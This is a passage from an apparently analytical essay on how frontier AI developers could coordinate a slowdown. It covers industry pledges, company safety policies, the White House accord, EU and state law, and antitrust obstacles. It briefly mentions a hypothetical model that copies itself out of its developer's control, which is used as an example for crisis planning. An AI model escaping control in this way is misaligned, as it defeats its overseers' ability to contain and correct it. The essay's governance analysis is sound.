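- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
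- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help build biological weapons or to act autonomously in dangerous ways

The third subject matters most for coordination. If all developers are to pause when one of them finds a dangerous capability, that developer needs a way to tell the others, and the agreement provides one. But sharing is voluntary, and the developer may have a commercial reason to keep quiet, since rivals would learn from the warning that the capability is achievable and worth pursuing. The members also did not announce any promise about how they would respond to such a warning.

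The members of the Frontier Model Forum have not published their full agreement. A writer in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell how, or whether, the Forum enforces it. In May 2026, the Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* still called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information. It described exchanges with governments as voluntary and sometimes informal.

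The Forum resembles the nuclear operators' institute, but it has no inspectors, ratings or insurer. Its members share information about dangers but not about how fast each is advancing, and sharing their progress would be risky under competition law. Only members receive the information, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member when the members signed the agreement.

### The Seoul commitments

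In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more companies signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would explain what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not do so for a model, it promised not to develop or deploy that model.

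On paper, that last promise is a commitment to pause, but each company chooses its own threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it. If two companies trained equally dangerous models, one could stop and the other carry on, and both would have kept their word. This makes the commitments easy to carry out, because no company needs to know what the others are doing, but it leaves the companies without a common standard.

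Signatories have a mixed record even on publishing their policies, the easiest part of the pledge to check. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none. xAI published a draft in time for the summit but finished the final version about three months after its own deadline.

Compliance was less obvious in Google's case. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The argument ended without a resolution because no institution had the job of deciding who was right.

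### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it committed to pausing training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of its safety work. According to TIME, it also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

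The company's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the most capable models. As with any partial slowdown, the strength of this reason depends on who would take the lead.

Critics replied that a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise just as that time approached. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that, without a fixed trigger, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

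The new condition has a further weakness if other companies copy it. Suppose three developers each promise to pause a dangerous model if they are at least three months ahead. At most one can be that far ahead, so at most one would have to pause. If they are within a few weeks of one another, none would have to, however dangerous their models are. Developers also have the most reason to cut corners in a close race. A promise to pause if the other two did would still work in a close race, provided each developer could check on the others.

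Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay its next main training run by at least six weeks. But rivals learned of the decision only then, whereas a firm promise made years ahead, if they believe it, lets them plan their own restraint around it.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Mengesha notes that before 2026, Anthropic's policy already let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the existing danger.

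Other developers have similar clauses. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, it said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind warns in its framework that some safeguards have much less value unless other developers use them too, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

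Meta's version, in its framework of February 2025, was less obvious. The most serious category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival's public model already made the same outcome possible, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable it, so a rival's careless release could relax the test for Meta.

Clauses like these could deter a careless release, because a developer that knows its rivals will respond has less to gain from going first. They work like the threat to race in a repeated game, and they have the same problem with false alarms. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 5 per cent chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that a rival has released a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If that developer then lowers its own safeguards, the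 other four can cite a real lapse as grounds for lowering theirs.

Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety efforts pushes in the opposite direction. If every developer made the same promise, one company's improvement would spread to all of them. But one company would still have to act first, and it is unclear whether a pause would count as a safety effort that the others would have to match.

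Several developers have already accepted that their restraint depends on their rivals' restraint, but each sets its own conditions and decides for itself whether they are met. A shared evaluator could make these conditions much safer by ruling on whether a rival's safeguards were weaker.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

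1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This is the most promising part of the accord for coordination, because they could use the meetings to agree on a common standard and revise it.

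National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", isn't legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets out no single testing method and appoints no common auditor. Each company therefore picks its own auditor, who checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". Since the company decides what its controls are meant to do, weak controls could pass if they work as planned.

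The government has since added some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials met the companies on 3 December, with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attending for xAI. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance by then. Outsiders can easily tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to tell whether its controls are adequate.

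The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* reports the argument that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could step in when a company breaks its commitments, because the commitments are public and the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. This is plausible for a definite promise, such as hiring an auditor by a certain date, but it would be harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". A company can also escape by openly withdrawing its promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, so the threat of an FTC case mainly discourages companies from pretending to comply.

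The accord sets no limit on speed, so companies can race harder as the danger falls. In Gan's model, audits that made safety research a quarter more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if companies kept to their old speed, but only to 66 per cent once they had sped up. Gan also points out that turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would still let each company choose its speed.

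Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. It also describes the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. The group's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The FTC chairman is one of its leaders. The group could recommend stronger oversight, but its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead.

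### What the law can compel

The European Union's AI Act imposes the same duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The developer has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while developers of older ones have until August 2027.

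The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €40 billion would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer that refuses.

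A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the law, but it has to find its own way of proving that it does. Refusing to sign the code therefore makes compliance somewhat less convenient but does not remove the duties, whereas a company that refuses to sign a voluntary pledge is not bound by it.

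European law is limited in two ways as a tool for slowing AI development. It regulates the risks of a model, not the rate at which models improve, so a developer can go as fast as it likes if it meets its duties at each step. It also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. The Commission would find it much harder to regulate a model that an American company uses only for its own research, and much of the recent acceleration has come from such use.

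California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. This gives the framework some legal force, but the developer can change it if it publishes the new version with an explanation, and the fine is tiny compared with the value of a lead over competitors.

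Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. Audits there no longer depend on a company's goodwill. In October 2026, California created a process for validating AI auditors, which could reduce the risk that companies choose weak ones. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent evaluation at the national level.

An audit law makes a company's safety claims more believable to its rivals, which helps with an assurance problem. It would help with a slowdown only if the auditor also had to check that the company was complying with a limit on the speed of development, and no state has set such a limit.

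### Which functions are missing

The table compares each arrangement with the six functions. "On paper" means the companies had agreed to something but had not put it into practice by early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Settles a standard | Tells each its part | Checks | Penalises | Revises | Deals with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Advice only | No | No | No known penalty | Advice only | No |
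| Seoul commitments | Each company sets its own | Yes, the same for all | No | No | No | No |
| Companies' own policies | Each company sets its own | No | Mostly the company itself | Only through laws such as California's | Yes, by the company alone | Some allow weaker safeguards if a rival's are weak |
| White House accord | On paper | Yes, with dates | On paper | No, unless the FTC acts | On paper | No |
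| EU duties | Yes | Yes, the same for all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covers any company selling in the EU |
| California and Illinois laws | Partly | Yes, the same for all | Incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Yes, but lightly in California | Only by changing the law | Covers only developers within the state's reach |

The EU comes closest to performing all six, though its powers are new. The table covers safety rules in general. For a slowdown, nearly every entry would be "No". Nobody has set a common limit on the speed of AI development, measures the pace of all developers, or can fine one for going too fast. METR has measured the pace of one company, with that company's permission.

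The existing bodies and pledges leave two gaps, even for ordinary safety rules. When one developer finds a dangerous capability, nobody decides what the others must do. And only the EU has any leverage over developers that stay outside the pledges, such as DeepSeek, which signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the accord. The EU loses that leverage if a developer doesn't need European customers.

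Several groups have plans to fill some of the gaps. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives its provisional name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). SAFA would write rules for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice. If it had existed in 2025, it might have settled the dispute over Google's late safety report.

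Demis Hassabis had proposed such a body in July, with American government backing. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulator for American stockbrokers. The Authority can fine and expel brokers. Expulsion is a severe penalty because federal law requires most brokers to belong, whereas a developer expelled from SAFA could carry on as before.

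The government could remedy this by giving SAFA legal backing, but Asianet Newsable reports that the White House told the three companies to find a consensus in the industry first. Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, so if consensus means everyone, Meta alone can keep the government out. He did sign the accord a few days later, including its regular meetings on standards, so he may object more to an authority over Meta than to discussion.

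Another pledge, the Paris call, followed in November. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed it alongside several governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, shut down systems that go wrong and develop common technical standards. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

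Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, who approves of the declaration's contents but expects it to fail unless regulators follow up. The signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which could be useful even without penalties because companies could at last compare one another's reports line by line.

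In September, 22 political leaders made a more ambitious proposal, asking the members of the United Nations to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that their statement does not specify the thresholds. The United States and China, where nearly all the frontier developers are, did not sign it.

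### When one company raises the alarm

Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* examines the first missing function in more detail. Each company has decided what should trigger extra precautions internally. But the companies have no shared vocabulary for an emergency, no agreed way to pass on a warning, and no common knowledge of what the others will do once they receive it. Mengesha argues that some critical conversations would take place for the first time during a crisis.

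Other fields have a mechanism for each of these problems. Nuclear authorities classify incidents on a common international scale, so an engineer in Japan knows roughly what a level 5 accident in France means. The International Health Regulations require countries to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international health emergency. In the United States, designated agencies regularly bring together the operators of each type of critical infrastructure.

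AI developers each have their own scale for rating risk. Anthropic has used "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI rates risks as "High" or "Critical", and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". If one company announced that a model had reached its top level, its rivals would have to work out what that meant on their own scales before deciding what to do. Some cases may not fit any scale, such as Mengesha's example of a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself.

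The study slightly overstates the gap, since the EU and California already require companies to report serious incidents to officials. Companies still lack a channel for reporting incidents to one another and an agreed response. The study also overstates the strength of existing policies when it says they contain firm commitments to halt, since Anthropic had weakened its own by the time the study appeared.

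Mengesha's proposed registry would let developers and public bodies exchange if-then plans before a crisis. One developer might plan to tell four named companies within 24 hours and stop training for 14 days if an outside evaluator confirms that its model has copied itself beyond the developer's control. Another might plan to check its own models within three days of such a warning. A company can file a plan whatever its rivals do, and once the plans fit together, the response to a crisis becomes coordinated.

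The exchange could make a large difference where developers face an assurance problem. In the earlier assurance game, holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else does so is above two-thirds. Suppose five developers are all willing to pause if the others do, and each thinks that any given rival has an independent 80 per cent chance of pausing. The chance that all four rivals pause is then 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so none pauses. If the plans raised each estimate from 80 per cent to just over 90, all five would pause.

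A plan can raise confidence that much only if rivals believe it. Mengesha would therefore reward good plans with access to public computing resources, government contracts or lighter regulation. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios and the rules for auditing plans. These incentives are realistic because governments already control them. Companies might learn to write impressive plans, as some have learned to write impressive safety policies, so the rewards should depend partly on how companies perform in drills.

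Honest plans are useful even when they show that a company won't pause. If one company files a plan to keep training whatever happens, the other four will know that a full pause would fail. They can then avoid pausing in vain, and campaigners will know whom to persuade. But a company might use its rivals' plans to choose the best moment to pull ahead, for example during their promised 14 days. That is a reason to restrict access to the detailed plans, as Mengesha suggests, though each company needs to see enough of the others' plans to trust them.

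Mengesha thinks transparency may be enough to improve coordination considerably, even without legal commitments. That is likely if the companies are willing to cooperate but unsure whether the others will. But if each company gains by racing even when the others pause, knowing their plans won't stop it, and somebody has to penalise it for racing.

### Is anybody in a position to stop?

Rosenbacke and colleagues doubt that even a willing company could stop, partly because of the money it has already committed. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them stretching years ahead. Even spread over ten years, the full amount would come to about $52 billion a year. The paper also argues that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down. Pressure from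 investors as well as rivals therefore leaves no one able to stop.

This argument is strong when applied to a long pause by one company. If Anthropic stopped improving its models for a year, it could lose customers while still having to pay its bills. The argument is weaker for a moderate slowdown, because a company that does less research can use the freed chips to serve paying customers. Under the contracts, a company loses more by leaving chips idle or missing its planned growth than by slowing research itself. Anthropic postponed a training run despite these commitments.

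The argument is also weaker if all the developers slow down. Investors in Anthropic fear that it will fall behind OpenAI, and that fear largely disappears if both hold back. They would still put up some resistance, because they would have to wait longer for new products and profits. Investment commitments therefore make slowing down harder but not impossible, and they make coordination more valuable. They are also a poor excuse, because the companies chose to sign them. A developer that knew it might have to slow down could have negotiated contracts that let it delay or resell some of the computing power.

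Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the power to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, with consequences for anyone who fails to use that power. By this definition, most existing arrangements provide no control. The Forum can pass on a warning, and an auditor under the accord can report a fault. The accord tells each board committee to make sure the company fixes problems, but it does not expressly give the committee the power to halt a training run. The European Commission has a power to stop, but mainly over models on the EU market.

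The paper's first step is small enough for one company to take alone. A developer would publish the name of the person who can stop a training run, the date that person received the power, and whether anyone has ever used or tested it. It would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long others need to check it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every eight weeks and evaluators need twelve weeks for each. After a year, the company will have built six models and the evaluators will have finished checking four. Publishing these two figures would not slow the company down, but outsiders could see the backlog and would have a definite figure to argue about.

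To show that small beginnings can work, the paper examines fifty older mechanisms, including football referees and the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. Almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But the paper covers only mechanisms that survived and doesn't count the single rules that other companies ignored, so it doesn't show how often such a start leads to anything larger. Anthropic's promise to pause was also one company's rule, and it lasted less than two and a half years.

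A rule that only requires disclosure should last longer, because a company gives up much less by following it. It would also help rivals coordinate, because a developer that wants to propose a pause or warn of a dangerous capability would know who at each of the other companies has the authority to act.

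## Checking whether competition law allows an agreement

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) aims to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and an agreement to slow AI development is very similar. Developers therefore need legal advice on what they may say before they discuss a pause with each other. The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements between two or more parties, so a company that decides by itself to delay a model does not breach it, even if the delay disappoints customers or the company hopes its rivals will follow.

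The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can sue over an illegal agreement, but customers and competitors bring most cases and can collect three times their losses if they win. The Department of Justice can also prosecute executives, who risk up to ten years in prison, though it normally brings criminal charges only for price-fixing and similar schemes.

### Why a slowdown resembles a cut in output

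Courts read the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, and they have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable. They condemn some agreements "per se", without asking what effect the agreements had or why the companies made them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

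If three steelmakers agree to produce a tenth less steel, prices rise and buyers are worse off. If AI developers agreed to slow down, their models would improve more slowly than under competition, though the developers would not necessarily limit how many people could use them. Holland & Knight think a court could still treat the slowdown as an output restriction, because the term can cover the quality and pace of production as well as the quantity.

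*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when the kind of agreement is unfamiliar or when an industry cannot offer its product without some cooperation. In a 1984 case about college football, the Supreme Court used the rule of reason because teams must agree on some rules before they can play. It still struck down the limits on televised games. AI developers can sell their models without agreeing on anything, so the novelty of a safety pause would give them a better argument for the rule of reason than the football case would.

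A safety motive offers developers only limited help. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on engineers bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided otherwise. Developers who claim that competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument. They would have a better defence for joint safety testing, which could give customers a more reliable product without limiting what any company may build. Holland & Knight similarly expect a court to take a more favourable view of companies that invest together in safety research but set their own timetables.

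### When public endorsement becomes an agreement

An agreement can be illegal without being secret, written or enforceable. In 1939, the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a Texas cinema chain had sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received it, and they largely complied. Although nobody could prove that the distributors had discussed it, the Court held that accepting an invitation to a common plan was enough for a conspiracy.

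The Court reached the opposite result in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet subscribers claimed that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had said publicly that entering a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar but wouldn't be right. The Court dismissed the claim because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its territory. The law allows companies to watch their rivals and adapt to them, so the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm slows because it sees the other slowing, would probably be lawful if the firms had made no agreement.

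The difficult cases lie between these two. If an executive publishes a proposal and a rival replies "I agree", the rival may be accepting an offer or expressing an opinion. A court would look at how specific the proposal was, whether the companies had been talking privately, and what they did afterwards. It would look especially for conduct that made sense for a company only if its rivals did the same.

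This creates a problem for developers who say they cannot slow down alone. If they are right, a slowdown by all of them is hard to explain without an agreement. A company that wants to slow down lawfully by itself would be wise to record its reasons, such as a failed safety test, and to decide independently of what its rivals have said.

Joint requests for legislation are much safer. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has held that competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition. Developers can therefore ask Congress to slow them all down, but agreeing to slow down before Congress acts would still be legally risky.

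### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes the four versions of a pause introduced earlier, which all follow the same basic procedure. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training it and any similar models, and withholds related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. Developers resume only after the danger has been investigated and the necessary safeguards are in place. Felstead assesses each version under section 1.

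| Version | What each developer promises | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, but it faces public pressure to pause | Little, if the decision is truly its own |
| Pausing agreement | It promises the other developers that it will pause when a model fails | Considerable, since a court may condemn the agreement per se |
| Mutual auditor | It promises a shared auditor that it will pause when any developer's model fails | Still substantial, though there is a better argument for the rule of reason |
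| Pausing requirement | Nothing, because the law requires it to pause | None for obeying the law |

The legal risk is greatest where developers have to rely on one another's promises. A conditional promise such as "we will pause if you do" is a sensible way to solve an assurance problem, but once a rival accepts it, it is also strong evidence of an agreement. Public pressure avoids this risk because it involves no promise, but it also loses most of the assurance a promise would provide.

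An agreement to pause might not give developers the assurance they want from a contract. Courts generally won't enforce an illegal agreement, so if the agreement violated competition law, a developer that kept to it could not expect to recover damages from one that broke it. The developers would have to rely on reputation or the threat to race, as they would without a contract.

Having each developer sign only with a mutual auditor may not remove the legal risk. Each developer would know that the others had signed, and one developer's failed test would stop its rivals' work. This is uncomfortably similar to the case of the eight distributors who all received the same letter. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests could help persuade a court to use the rule of reason, since they give developers less freedom to choose when to restrict output. Even if the court did,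 developers would still have to win the argument about benefits and harms.

Developers might also exchange commercially sensitive information, such as release dates and pricing plans, which would help them collude even without an explicit agreement. An auditor could reduce this risk by announcing only its verdict, as suggested earlier, to keep these details from rivals.

Felstead also applies the distinction to OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own. Assisting the rival creates most of the legal risk, because the rival would presumably have to consent, and the arrangement could then become an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

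### Buist v. Anthropic

A lawsuit is now testing some of these questions. On 18 September 2026, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. SpaceXAI is a newer name for Musk's company xAI, and Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that it has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California. They pay for at least one of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, and want to represent all paid subscribers in the United States.

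Their complaint alleges that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. It treats Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer that the leaders of the other companies accepted by endorsing the essay the same day. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

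The plaintiffs also cite the order of events to argue that the companies recognised the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

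That argument seems weaker than the evidence about the talks. A company may ask for a waiver out of caution, and Altman said only that OpenAI could begin providing confidence in its safety, which might mean letting in evaluators. Several weeks of private work could matter much more, but only if it was about slowing down. If the companies had spent those weeks comparing safety tests, the plaintiffs would have shown that they cooperated, but not that they agreed to slow down.

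The July statement by employees may also help the plaintiffs. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint quotes the statement's reference to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs can argue that companies under such pressure would not all have independently offered to slow down. But the statement was also a request for government support, and such requests are generally lawful.

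The plaintiffs allege that subscribers will get less for their money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of ten million subscribers for a year. Their loss would be $120 million, and a court would triple it to $360 million. Each company could be liable for the whole sum, including losses by its rivals' subscribers. The $1 would be hard to prove, because nobody can observe how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs also want an injunction, which could end any agreement and wouldn't require a precise estimate of the loss.

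The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. Financial Express (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking the government for safety rules or an exemption. But they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase that CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes from the complaint. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the engineers.

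The companies' reported defence has so far been procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and send it to arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of early December, no ruling had been reported on whether the companies had made an agreement or whether the per se rule would apply to one.

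If the companies contest the substance, they will probably argue that their leaders expressed opinions about policy and set no limit that anyone could follow. That argument is strong on the public statements alone. It would also be awkward to make, because it implies that the executives' support for pacing gave people who hoped for a slowdown little reason to expect one.

In November, four non-profits asked a court for nearly the opposite. They want it to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence from developing or releasing new models. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, they rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers a wide range of unlawful business conduct, and say the companies are endangering public health. If they won, the companies would be following a court order and wouldn't need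 an agreement with one another. But a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry over harms that have mostly not happened yet.

### Making coordination lawful

Companies that want to cooperate on safety research already have some protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government in advance, a winning plaintiff can recover only actual losses, so the damages in the earlier example would fall from $360 million to $120 million.

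Felstead thinks joint work on attacking models to find their weaknesses, or on measuring their robustness, would probably qualify. A pause probably would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a partner's products. It also excludes dividing up markets and exchanging commercial information that the research doesn't reasonably require. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

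The act also protects organisations that write technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them. A body such as the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI might therefore be protected while its members were not. To qualify for this protection, it would have to follow open and balanced procedures, which may be hard for a body that three leading developers set up.

Developers can also ask the Department of Justice to review a plan in advance. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Even a favourable reply states only the department's present intention, and it doesn't stop subscribers from suing. Felstead suspects that developers have avoided the procedure because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried. It still seems worth trying for a narrow plan, since a favourable reply would reduce the risk of prosecution.

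General guidance could help in the same limited way. From 2000 to 2024, Department of Justice and FTC guidelines on collaboration between competitors presumed some joint projects lawful. One safe zone covered partners with no more than 20 per cent of the market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. The leading AI developers would struggle to meet either test if they all took part. Felstead wants new guidelines with a safe zone for AI safety research, but acknowledges that they would not bind private plaintiffs.

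Congress could remove the risk by passing an exemption. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did this for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI, which would allow companies to share "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of frontier models. As worded, it would protect a developer that warned its rivals about a dangerous capability, but it might not protect an agreement to stop training in response. If Congress wanted to allow such pauses, the exemption would have to mention them explicitly.

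Getting any exemption through Congress may be difficult. Huamani quotes Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, as saying that "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies.

The president may be able to act more quickly under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a legal defence against antitrust claims. In 2020, the government used it to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. An agreement on AI pacing might meet the requirements if officials considered the danger a matter of national defence, but the present administration has shown little interest in slowing the industry.

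Informal encouragement from officials would not exempt an agreement from competition law. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that the government knew of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that officials could not create an exemption by tolerating the scheme. The White House accord therefore doesn't by itself protect the signatories if they use their meetings on standards to agree on a pace of development.

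The simplest way to avoid the competition-law problem is for Congress to require every developer to stay below a certain limit. Each developer would comply because the law required it, without having to promise its rivals anything, and the law would penalize any that exceeded the limit. But legislators would have to choose the limit and keep it up to date, which developers could probably do faster and with better information. Congress might therefore let an industry body draft the limit and a government agency approve it.

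European law is similar in structure but more explicit about technology. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that "limit or control" technical development. An agreement can still be lawful if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and preserves substantial competition. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research projects, and Felstead quotes its reasoning that pooling skills can bring better products sooner. The exemption does not cover agreements to limit output, and for competitors it generally applies only up to a combined market share of 25 per cent. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. American approval would not protect developers from a similar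 case in Europe, where fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### Do safety agreements protect the leaders?

The diesel case shows why regulators are suspicious of rivals who discuss safety technology, as does an earlier American case. In 1969, the US Department of Justice accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting this. An agreement to cooperate on safety can leave a product less safe if it removes each company's incentive to outdo its rivals on safety.

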